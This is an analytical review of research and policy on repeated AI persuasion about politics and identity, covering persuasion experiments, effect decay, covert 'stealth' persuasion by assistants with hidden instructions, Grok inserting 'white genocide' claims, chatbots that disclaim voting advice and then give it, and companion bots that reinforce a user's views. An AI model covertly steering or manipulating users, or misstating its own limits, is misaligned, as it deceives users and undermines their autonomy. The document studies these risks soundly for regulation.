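# Limits on repeated one-to-one persuasion by AI agents

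## What a limit on repeated AI persuasion would cover

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, draft text and carry out tasks through conversation. Companion chatbots use the same technology, but people turn to them for an ongoing social or emotional relationship. Many of these systems remember earlier conversations, and some can start new ones. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey which found that about half of US adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. Someone who talks with the same system every day will sometimes bring up an election or their religion, and the replies may favour one side. Should lawmakers or AI companies limit how often an AI agent may argue with one person about politics or identity, or at least make the agent declare that it is doing so?

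A limit could be a cap, a disclosure duty or a design rule. A cap sets a maximum on something countable, such as conversations, minutes or messages the agent initiates. A disclosure duty requires whoever runs the agent to tell users either that they are talking to an AI (identity disclosure) or that the AI is trying to persuade them, in which direction and on whose instructions (intent disclosure). A design rule restricts how the agent's makers build or instruct it, for instance by forbidding it to bring up an election unless the user does. Some chatbot laws already combine these tools, though they mostly address children and emotional dependence.

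### Informing, persuading and manipulating

From here on, "AI agent" means a deployed AI system that converses with people and can act or start contact on its own. The deployer is the company, campaign or other body that offers the agent to the public and sets its instructions, and it may not be the firm that trained the underlying model. Political topics are elections, candidates, parties, public policy and contested social issues. Identity topics are religion, ethnicity, nationality, gender and sexuality, which bear on who people take themselves to be. The two often overlap, since an argument about immigration can be a policy question for one user and a question about her own family for another.

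An agent discussing a ballot measure on rent control informs a user when it explains what the measure would change and who supports it. It persuades her when it gives evidence that rent control protects tenants and urges her to vote yes. It manipulates her when it remembers that she is afraid of losing her flat and tells her, without evidence, that she will lose it by Christmas if the measure fails.

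El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by method. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to impair the person's decision-making. They concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session. Informing is no easier to separate from persuading. An agent that gives a user only true facts about rent control, but selects only those that favor one side, is doing both.

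Persuasion ordinarily means an attempt to change what someone believes, prefers or does. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of AI persuasion doesn't require an attempt, only that the output is likely to convince people to "shape, reinforce, or change" their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. A rule based on likely effects would cover an agent that hardens a user's opinions although nobody told it to, which a rule based on aims would miss, but it could also cover a great many harmless conversations.

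Persuasion is overt when the conversation is openly devoted to arguing for a position, whether or not the agent admits its aim, and stealth when the agent slips undisclosed arguments into conversations about something else. Each time a person encounters a persuasive message or conversation of either kind is one exposure. Exposures are one of the things a cap might count.

### What an advertisement or a canvasser cannot do

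A television advertisement gives every viewer the same message and can't respond to objections. A canvasser can respond, but has other people to visit and probably won't be back. An AI agent is available at any hour. It can resume an argument days later and tailor its replies to what it has stored about the user's job, family and earlier objections. Extra conversations also cost the deployer very little, so a campaign that could afford one visit from a volunteer could afford a chat every evening.

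El-Sayed and colleagues think generative AI has a new risk profile for similar reasons. A manipulative strategy can adjust to the user's replies in real time, and a long exchange lets persuasion advance in steps too small to notice. Humans also review almost none of these conversations, whereas anyone can watch a television advertisement and complain about it.

A close friend or a priest also remembers past conversations, answers objections and comes back next week. People have always changed each other's politics this way, and few would want a law against it. But a friend persuades only a handful of people, and does so on her own behalf, while a deployer can alter every conversation its agent holds, possibly millions of them, on the same day by rewriting one set of instructions.

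The agent is also limited because the user normally picks the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) point out in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that few people bring up any given political topic, and that an assistant that raises it uninvited risks detection and loses users. Their field experiment found that a single overt conversation moved opinion about ten times as much as eight weeks of stealth persuasion. Memory and constant availability give an agent the opportunity to persuade, but a case for caps needs evidence that repetition works.

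### Four situations a rule could treat differently

Sometimes users ask an AI for its opinion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a voter who consulted Claude about the Los Angeles mayoral primary and was advised to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over City Council member Nithya Raman. A voter like this wants an opinion and knows it comes from an AI, so capping such conversations would withhold help that an adult sought.

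The better-founded worry about voting advice from chatbots is that it may be bad. In *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, Erikson (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority warned voters against using chatbots around the 2025 parliamentary election, because popular ones vastly over-recommended two of the 15 parties. Brazil's electoral court went further and banned chatbot voting advice in March 2026. Erikson thinks the ban went too far, because party platforms and conventional voting guides mostly serve people who already follow politics, while a chatbot can adjust to the level of those who don't. She proposes independent audits of the advice instead. She also notes that chatbots often state that they can't give voting advice and then suggest a candidate anyway, which should make regulators wary of any rule that a standard disclaimer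 would satisfy.

A company can also quietly instruct its assistant to favour a view. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's network X, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues use the episode to illustrate the fear that a company could steer what millions of users believe. They add that a competent attempt would be much less blatant, and might just give some sources or arguments more weight than others. A company could also favour a view because it is paid to. Erikson points to OpenAI's tests of advertising in ChatGPT and to the possibility of sponsored political content inside answers. In these cases the user hasn't asked for persuasion and doesn't know about it. A disclosure of intent would inform her, but a company that hides its instructions is unlikely to volunteer one, so a duty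 to disclose would achieve little unless outsiders can check compliance.

A campaign that runs a chatbot to win people over has, by contrast, a declared interest in the result. Such a chatbot most resembles a canvasser or a political advertisement, and many countries already require these advertisements to name who authorised them. The European Union also requires disclosure of how a political advertisement was targeted, a rule that Erikson would like other governments to extend to chatbots, though she admits that the major platforms responded by dropping political advertising in the EU. Model makers add their own conditions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, forbids customers to use it for deceptive political campaigns or for fake content meant to influence political discourse. A cap on repeated contact applies most naturally to campaigns, because the deployer is identifiable, its aim is known,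 and someone could count its contacts. The hard case is a campaign chatbot that is honest about who runs it and why, and that a voter enjoys arguing with every night.

A companion chatbot can also persuade by drifting into agreement with its user. Suppose a man complains to his companion each evening about the religious minority in his town, and the companion, built to be warm and supportive, sympathises. After some months his view is firmer and he has heard nothing against it, though no one at the company wanted this. El-Sayed and colleagues observe that chatbots can persuade without being designed to, and cite a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him. Their definition also covers the companion, since it includes reinforcing a belief. But a rule requiring disclosure of intent would not help, because there is no intent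 to disclose, and a cap on arguing would have no effect, because the companion never argues. The remaining options are a cap on total contact, which would also restrict conversations about football and loneliness, or a design rule about how the companion responds when such a subject comes up.

### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which is based on 250,000 conversations on the consumer app Claude.ai. Velez and colleagues date the conversations to 21–27 September 2026. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Requests for a recommendation on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, which is about 25 conversations in a sample of that size. Requests that broke the company's election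 rules made up 0.002%.

These shares rise steeply as a vote approaches. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, so the election share had grown roughly tenfold in six weeks. Most people still wanted information, but for judicial races and ballot measures they were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding. That is a little worrying, because voters may be relying on chatbots most in the contests where chatbots have the least information. Erikson also reports a follow-up study by the Dutch authority, which found that in municipal elections chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones, apparently because they had less information about the local ones.

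The share of conversations that count as political depends heavily on the definition. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used Anthropic's data for April and May 2026 and put politics at half a percent of US conversations, about the same as home furnishing. It counted conversations mainly about politics and public records, whereas the 5.75% figure includes any conversation that touches on a public issue. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In eight states with May primaries, the political share rose by about 20% relative to states that voted later.

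Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.3 million publicly available conversations from 2023 to 2025, mostly with ChatGPT, and found political content in 3.9%. His definition is broad enough to include a complaint to a government agency. Users mostly wanted explanations, drafts and help with documents, and few expressed an opinion. The conversations come from people who agreed to release them, tried out models on a comparison site or shared a link, so the percentage does not estimate the share among chatbot users in general. Individual issues come up much less often than politics as a whole. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built for their experiment, 0.3% of conversations concerned immigration and 0.04% concerned abortion.

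Surveys, which count people instead of conversations, give quite different numbers. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 US adults in late September, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Earlier in the year, the polling firm Change Research asked registered voters where they were likely to learn about candidates, and 15% named a chatbot while 62% named friends, family or colleagues, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March survey of 1,000 adults, 63% were uncomfortable with letting a chatbot help them choose a candidate, and about 56% said they never used one to inform themselves about politics. Erikson cites figures showing that nearly 5% of British voters had already used a chatbot to decide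 how to vote before the local elections of May 2026, and that one in ten Dutch citizens planned to in 2025.

The figures of 10% of adults and 0.01% of conversations are largely compatible. If each user held ten conversations a week, and one user in ten asked for a recommendation once during a ten-week campaign, those requests would make up 0.1% of conversations. The measured rate was a tenth of that, but it comes from a week in September, well before most people had to decide, and the poll included people who only planned to ask.

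The most important number for a rule about repetition is how many people return to the same political or identity topic with the same agent week after week, and none of these figures includes it. These people could be a very small group and still have most of the conversations that a cap would stop.

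## What one conversation does to opinions, and what repetition adds

A cap on political conversations would protect users only if later conversations persuade them further than the first. If the first conversation produces nearly all the persuasion, limiting the agent to one a week would prevent many conversations but reduce persuasion very little. Researchers have measured the effect of a single conversation in tens of thousands of people, but they know far less about the effect of a fifth or tenth.

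In most of the experiments, participants rate their agreement with a policy statement on a scale from 0 to 100, chat with an AI instructed to argue for the statement, and then rate their agreement again. A randomly chosen control group has no chat or chats about something nonpolitical. The effect of the conversation is the gap between the two groups' final ratings, in percentage points.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Averaged across the set-ups tested, conversations shifted opinions by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who started out disagreeing. The conversations lasted about nine minutes and shifted opinions 41 to 52% more than a 200-word written message for the same side. The most effective of the eight persuasion strategies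 tested was telling the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence.

Telling the model about the user mattered much less. Some versions were given the person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and some were also trained on details such as age, gender and party. The gain averaged 0.4 points and never exceeded 1. This is some evidence that tailoring arguments to each user adds little, although many people worry about agents with long memories doing so. The evidence isn't strong, because a few survey answers reveal much less about someone than a year of daily chats.

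Opinions about candidates may be harder to move than opinions about policies. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a chat of about six minutes shifted American voters' support by nearly four points out of 100, which is still considerably more than video advertisements or digital flyers usually achieve.

### AI against canvassers and champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI systems with people who argue professionally or competitively. UK participants rated one of ten policy statements, and the platform then matched them at random with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. A typical conversation had six turns and took 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

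The human persuaders had every encouragement. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten statements themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm, and the typical one had held about 10,000 such conversations in his or her career. All of them lost to the AI systems, which moved opinion by about 13 points:

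| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In the first two experiments, even the best human persuader had an estimated effect of only 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for AI. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

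The second experiment is more useful to anyone writing rules, because the researchers tried to find out why the AI won. They brought back 43 of the debaters and gave them eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could argue with the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Coaching helped a little at most, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

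Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI wait 92 seconds and keep to about 55 words, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The slowed AI's conversations had as many turns as before, so user fatigue doesn't explain the result. But the number of checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and that number closely predicted persuasion across all the human and AI groups. Participants also found the slowed AI's arguments weaker and felt they had learned less, while their sense that it understood them fell only about half as much.

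The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and people who had received more false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. If the advantage comes from the volume of argument, a rule could limit words instead of conversations. But the experimenters changed length and speed together, so nobody can yet tell whether a word limit alone would be enough.

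All these participants were paid to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues had already warned in 2025 that people may not sustain demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants. A trusted friend might be more persuasive than a debating champion, and so might an agent that the user has come to trust, but a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot can't test that.

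### How much of the effect lasts

Most of the change in opinion disappears, much of it within weeks. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, when 36% of the original effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had talked with AI systems, debaters or canvassers. The 2,782 who re-rated the policy statements had had their conversations five to ten months earlier, with a median of ten. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

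A shift of 1.9 points that lasts ten months is impressive for one 14-minute chat, and it is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. But a campaign that talked to voters in January would have little of the effect left by November. This fading is probably the strongest reason for a campaign to repeat a conversation.

Velez and colleagues measured the effect in the weeks in between. In a pilot before the main experiment mentioned in the previous section, they paid participants to talk with an assistant that argued that social media is good for mental health, and compared them with others whose assistant gave a balanced account. The effect was initially 0.17 standard deviations (SD). This unit expresses a change relative to how widely people's answers vary, so researchers can compare results from different scales. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks, then stayed between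 0.06 and 0.08 SD for some weeks. After nine weeks it was 0.03 SD and no longer statistically significant.

Changes in opinion are also an unreliable guide to changes in behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had AI systems urge people to sign real petitions. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gathered the most signatures, and the correlations between the two effects were 0.05 and 0.18, neither distinguishable from zero. Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue was very effective at changing opinions, but it was the least effective instruction for gathering signatures.

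Opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Nightly conversations could therefore get a committed supporter to sign, give money or turn up without changing her opinion, and research that measured only opinions would miss that effect.

### If the effects simply added up

The decay figures allow a first guess at what repetition does. Suppose that each exposure adds the same number of points, e, and that a fixed share, r, of everything accumulated so far survives until the next exposure. Just after the second conversation the total is e + er. Just after the third it is e + er + er², and after n conversations it is

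e(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

Since r is less than 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero as the conversations continue, and the total levels off at e / (1 − r). At that point each new conversation only replaces what has faded since the last one.

If there is one conversation a month, with e = 10 points and r = 0.4 (close to the figures from the 2025 experiments), the totals after the first four conversations are 10, 14, 15.6 and 16.2 points, and the limit is about 16.7. Just before each new conversation, the total has dropped back to less than 7. On these assumptions, monthly conversations never produce twice the effect of a single one, and the first three bring the total close to the limit, so a monthly cap would look quite protective.

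Weekly conversations would raise the limit to about 53 points if the change in opinion fades exponentially, losing the same fraction every week. If 40% of a change survives a month, about 81% survives a week (0.4 to the power of 7/30), so the limit is 10 / 0.19. Four weekly conversations would produce a shift of 30 points. With daily conversations the calculated limit is above 300 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

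So at least one assumption is wrong, because a person who starts at 60 can't gain 53 points, let alone 300. The ten-month data also contradict the assumption that the effect fades at a constant rate. If 40% survived each month, about one ten-thousandth (0.4 to the power of 10) would be left after ten months, and an effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to roughly a thousandth of a point. Hackenburg and colleagues measured 1.9 points. The comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments with different AI systems, but a discrepancy of more than a thousandfold is too large for those differences to explain.

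Assuming that opinion change fades at a constant rate works reasonably well over shorter periods. For the social media pilot, it predicts that the 0.17 SD effect falls to about 0.09 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine, very close to what Velez and colleagues found. The assumption fails over longer periods because most of the change fades early and the rest lasts a long time.

A better account of fading makes the formula's forecast more extreme. Suppose that 15% of each ten-point change is permanent, which is about the share left after ten months. Each conversation would then add 1.5 permanent points, and a year of weekly conversations would add 78, before counting the part that fades. The mistaken assumption is that every conversation adds the same amount.

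There are several reasons to expect later conversations to add less. The simplest is that someone who has moved from 50 to 80 has only 20 points left to move. Consistent with this, people who begin in disagreement shift more than the average participant. If each conversation covers a fifth of the remaining distance to full agreement, a person who starts at 50 still moves 10 points the first time, but the total shift from weekly conversations levels off at about 28 points instead of 53, and the shift from daily ones stays within the scale. A 28-point shift is still large, and this estimate assumes that the AI has as many arguments to offer in the tenth conversation as in the first.

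A second conversation on the same issue would probably move opinion less than the first. In the debating experiments, the slowed AI moved opinion by about 10 points with 12 claims, and the fast AI by about 14 points with 37. The relationship was roughly logarithmic, with each doubling of the number of claims adding between two and three points. If a second conversation amounted to another 37 claims, it would therefore add only two or three points. This estimate is only tentative, because it extrapolates from single conversations and a week's break may let people come back to the subject fresh.

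Long conversations show a similar slowdown. In the exchanges that *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) analyses, people changed their stance less often as the conversation went on, and after about the twentieth turn they mostly kept their position.

How quickly e shrinks from one conversation to the next therefore matters most for a cap. Unlimited conversations do little more harm than two or three if e shrinks fast, but if it shrinks slowly, it could be worth regulating whether contact is weekly or monthly.

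### Eight weeks of passing mentions

The experiment by Velez and colleagues is the most realistic test so far of long-term persuasion. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and gave them an AI assistant with the usual features, including web search, voice and file uploads. Participants who already used another assistant could import its notes about them. Everyone then had four weeks to get used to the new assistant.

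In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people. For 1,422 of them, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. It could do this at most once per conversation and in only a sentence or two. The remaining 1,738 used the assistant without the instruction. At the end of the eight weeks, 632 of them had one conversation about basic income with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

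The researchers had picked a subject, basic income, on which persuasion should be easy. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, politicians in both parties have supported similar ideas, and it bears on everyday matters such as jobs and household money. Yet eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, an estimate barely distinguishable from zero, while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. Measured as support for the government paying every adult citizen about $1,500 a month, the stealth effect corresponds to 1 percentage point and the overt effect to 21. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no sign of the stealth effect building up.

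Part of the explanation is that the assistant seldom had a chance to persuade anyone. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the stealth group had come across any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the final share to 60%. Not every mention included an argument. People in the stealth group had an average of 1.2 conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side, and more than half had none.

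The stealth arguments also had a small effect on the people who received them, an estimated 0.068 SD, or about a fifth of the overt conversation's effect. Sentences about basic income totalled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation and 212 in the overt one. This agrees with the debating experiments, in which persuasion depended on the quantity of argument.

To test whether more exposure changed opinions more, Velez and colleagues ran each participant's earlier conversations through the persuasive assistant to estimate how many openings for persuasion that person was likely to offer. The third with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect on their opinions was no larger. This is only weak evidence against accumulation, because it compares roughly two asides with roughly one.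 If each aside shifted opinion by 0.03 SD, the difference would have been hard to detect in this experiment.

The timing results fit quick fading a little better. The effect was 0.099 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those with an opening in the past seven days. The researchers did not assign people to these groups, so other differences between the groups could explain the gap.

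Users in the stealth group were 0.13 SD more inclined than those with the ordinary assistant to think that their assistant was trying to persuade them. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it and 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it to a friend. They didn't send significantly fewer messages, but the researchers were paying them for each week with ten conversations. Velez and colleagues take these results as support for their view that a pushier assistant would lose users or get caught.

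That argument is convincing for a general assistant, which most people open to do something else. It is less reassuring for a companion chatbot whose users come for the conversation itself, or a campaign chatbot whose users enjoy arguing.

The figure of 0.034 SD measures the effect of brief insertions into conversations about other things, with little more than one insertion per person on average. In a debate about caps, it could easily be mistaken for the effect of eight weeks of political argument. No one in the experiment had more than one overt conversation about basic income. It is also unknown how long the effect of the overt conversation lasted among these voters, because the researchers dropped a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later once they saw how small the stealth effect was.

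### Trials with repeated conversations

A direct test would give some people one overt conversation about an issue, give others five or ten about the same issue, and compare their opinions months later. No published trial appears to have done this. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research to find out whether repeated conversations "sustain or compound" the effects they measured. Their participants averaged about four conversations each, but within each experiment every conversation was about a different policy.

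Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closest to testing what repetition adds. They had 999 UK adults debate government policy with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The AI always argued in favour of the policy, and participants rated their support for it before and after each debate. But participants chose from a list of 25 policies, so a person could go through all twenty debates without repeating a topic. The study would have come closer to the right experiment if each person had debated the same policy throughout. The paper reports results on the AI's appeal, emotional attachment and wellbeing, but not on support for the policies.

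The experiment does show that people can tolerate a political argument every day. About 91% of those who started were still taking part at the end, and the share was similar among those who talked about their feelings instead. They were paid volunteers, but they rated the political conversations as more helpful than the emotional ones. Half of the participants had an AI that remembered earlier conversations. They noticed its memory, but it made no measurable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the AI.

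*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) did keep the topic fixed. It collects conversations with 770 Italian adults, each of whom talked to the same AI system about the same topic once a week for four weeks. The topics were climate change, math anxiety and health misinformation, so only some of the conversations were political. After ten turns, participants rated how convinced they still were of their original arguments and how far the conversation had changed their opinion.

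Other researchers can use these ratings to see whether self-reported change grows or shrinks over the month, which the paper presenting the data does not report. They can't use them to measure persuasion as the experiments above did, because there was no control group and the AI had no side to defend. Its instructions were to point out fallacies in the person's arguments, keep its answers to about 100 words and never let the user change the subject. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four conversations, and those who stayed may have been unusually patient or interested.

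The clearest sign that people might become more receptive comes from a month of dialogues about misinformation. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that the rate at which users agreed with the AI rose from 20.9% at the start to 28.5% in the fourth week. The increase after the second week was too small to distinguish from chance. Growing trust could explain the rise, but users may also have learned that the AI was usually right about false stories, which would make it sensible to agree more often.

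If trust does grow, it could counteract the decline in e, at least for a while. In the four weeks before the basic income experiment began, participants' average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Stealth persuasion then had a somewhat larger effect on those who trusted the assistant (0.060 SD against 0.021 SD), but Velez and colleagues could not rule out that this difference was chance. No one has measured how much, if at all, trust raises e in overt political conversations, or how quickly running out of arguments reduces it.

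### What advertisers know about repetition

In *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion*, Cacioppo and Petty (1979) had students hear the same persuasive message one, three or five times. Agreement was higher after three hearings than after one, but fell after five. This happened whether the message supported or opposed what the students already thought.

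The proposed explanation has two stages. At first, repetition gives people more chances to take in the message's arguments and see their merits. Then they grow bored or irritated and start to look for objections. The students' thoughts fitted this account, since counterarguments became rarer and then more common again. Their memory of the message kept improving, so forgetting can't explain why agreement dropped.

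*Advertising Repetition* (Schmidt and Eisend, 2015) combined the results of many advertising experiments. Attitudes peaked at around ten exposures and then declined, while recall was still rising at the eighth. Repetition improved attitudes more when exposures were spaced out and when people were not very involved with the product. The peak came later than it did for students who had to listen to an argument several times in one sitting, as one would expect, because a short advertisement that someone half notices takes longer to become tiresome.

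We can't tell from either curve where the effect of a series of conversations would peak. People tire of an advertisement largely because it stays the same, and an AI agent doesn't have to repeat itself. If a user objects on Monday that rent control reduces the supply of housing, the agent can return on Thursday with evidence about supply, and the week after with a story about a family like hers. Because each conversation gives her something new to take in, she may get the benefits of Cacioppo and Petty's first stage each time without the boredom that sets off the second.

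Besides getting bored, people can become irritated that an agent is trying to persuade them, even if it never repeats itself. An agent that argues openly reveals its aim at once. In the basic income experiment, participants rated the overt chatbot 1.55 SD more likely to be trying to persuade them than a chatbot that talked about autumn. They might tolerate being persuaded in one paid session but avoid the chatbot the next evening.

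A conversation also requires the user to take part, which an advertisement doesn't. A viewer can see a commercial ten times while she waits for her programme, but she will have ten conversations with an agent only if she keeps answering. The people who reach the tenth will tend to be those who like the agent or already agree with it, because those it annoys will have left. Some of those who remain may have little room left to change their opinions, though an agent could still press them to act. The effect of ten exposures to a commercial is therefore no basis for a cap of ten conversations. The effect of conversations could peak earlier because users recognise the agent's aim, or later because its arguments keep changing.

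## Attachment to a chatbot used every day

Someone who talks with the same agent every day may grow used to it, trust it, confide in it, rely on its advice and find it hard to end a conversation. Each of these changes could help an agent that later argues for a candidate. A user is less wary of a familiar agent and asks for less proof from one she trusts. The agent can learn from what she confides which arguments might work, her habit of taking its advice may extend to voting, and she hears more of its arguments if she is slow to leave. Researchers have measured all five changes in trials lasting from five days to four weeks, but there is much less evidence on whether any of them makes people easier to persuade about politics.

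### Wanting more while liking it less

Kirk and colleagues ran the largest of these trials. Of the 2,028 UK adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation. Over four weeks, 999 of them debated policy with an AI every weekday, while the other 997 discussed their health, careers and relationships with it. A further 1,506 people had a single conversation and came back a month later. The researchers recruited the month-long and single-conversation groups from the same pool but didn't assign people to them at random, so comparisons between the two are less reliable than comparisons within each.

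Kirk and colleagues mainly varied how hard the AI tried to form a relationship. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences of its own, and takes an interest in the user as a friend would. Written instructions can produce this behavior, but a user can undo it by asking for a different manner, so the researchers changed the model's internal processing instead. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers. The researchers computed an extra list, called a steering vector, from about 16,000 examples that each paired a warm reply with a cold one. Adding this vector to the model's own numbers makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cold ones more likely. Each participant talked with one of five versions of the model, which differed in whether the vector was multiplied by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to set the strength of the effect. Multiplying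 by 0 left the model unchanged.

At first people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the warm versions lost appeal and the cold ones gained it. People never found the warm versions more helpful, but they became more attached to them over the month. They were 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended, felt 10 points better understood, and finished the trial 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. A single conversation with a warm version had no detectable effect on that inclination a month later.

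Research on addiction distinguishes liking an experience from wanting to repeat it, and Kirk and colleagues think wanting grew here while liking did not. Sadness at parting from the chatbot rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and a little faster for the warm ones, while enjoyment of the warm ones fell and people felt less and less understood. But most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, along with work that paid £12 an hour. This makes it weaker evidence of a growing craving than a steady rise would have been.

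Participants' behavior gives some support to their self-reports. At the end of the study, the researchers announced that the servers would shut down and let everyone choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra, but 44% chose it. The odds of choosing it were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation.

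For 23% of participants, sadness at parting from the chatbot rose while enjoyment fell, which is a worrying pattern. Both rose for 45%, the most common pattern, as they might in a new friendship. The researchers sorted people by the direction of change, however slight, so the 23% is not a rate of dependence. The warm versions made the worrying pattern more common, especially in personal conversations. About one more person showed it for every 11 who discussed their lives with a warm version instead of debating policy with a cold one.

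Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a warmth multiplier of 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because people disliked such effusive behaviour from a machine. Commercial chatbots are not far below the peak. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. Scores rose each year, and the typical 2025 model matched a multiplier of about 0.28. A third of the participants had already used AI for companionship or emotional support in the year before the trial, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. A rule that covered only apps sold as companions would miss many of these people.

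People who discussed their own lives with the AI relied on it about 9 points more than those who debated policy, and the gap widened from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. They also confided in it more freely, and that gap grew from 4 points to 9. Personal conversations were more likeable at first, but most of that advantage faded. After a month, the people who had them were in slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy (by 0.06 SD).

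Arguing about politics every night is thus a comparatively poor way to make someone attached to an agent. A user would probably be more attached to an agent that had spent months helping her through her divorce before mentioning the election. A cap on the number of political conversations would not limit the conversations about her divorce.

### Familiarity and trust

People get used to a new chatbot quickly. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for advice about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Their sense of closeness to it averaged 4.2 and rose by about 0.6 points between the first day and the last. They also found it more competent and useful each day.

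One version of the chatbot had a record of earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user drawn from a long questionnaire, and the third had neither. Closeness, perceived competence and usefulness grew at about the same rate with all three, although the researchers had expected personalisation to matter. This suggests that repetition has more effect than personalisation, but the study can't quite prove it because it had no comparison group that talked to the chatbot only once. Each day also had its own topic, so the order of the topics may explain part of the rise.

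Closeness may well grow for a few days and then fade, which would reconcile this growth with Kirk and colleagues' finding that people felt less understood as the weeks went by. Kirk and colleagues first asked about attachment after five conversations, which is when Akbulut and colleagues stopped.

People who already have an AI companion seem to need very little contact to get used to a new one. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, gave 110 of them a plain chatbot to talk to once a week. In the third week, their impressions of it began to resemble their impressions of their own companion. If this is typical, limiting a campaign's agent to one conversation a week would delay people's familiarity with it by only about two weeks, and the campaign could benefit from habits people had formed with another company's product.

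Participants' trust in the assistant grew only slightly in the month before Velez and colleagues began their stealth persuasion. After eight weeks of hidden arguments, participants were a little more suspicious of the assistant's aims than the control group, but they trusted it just as much.

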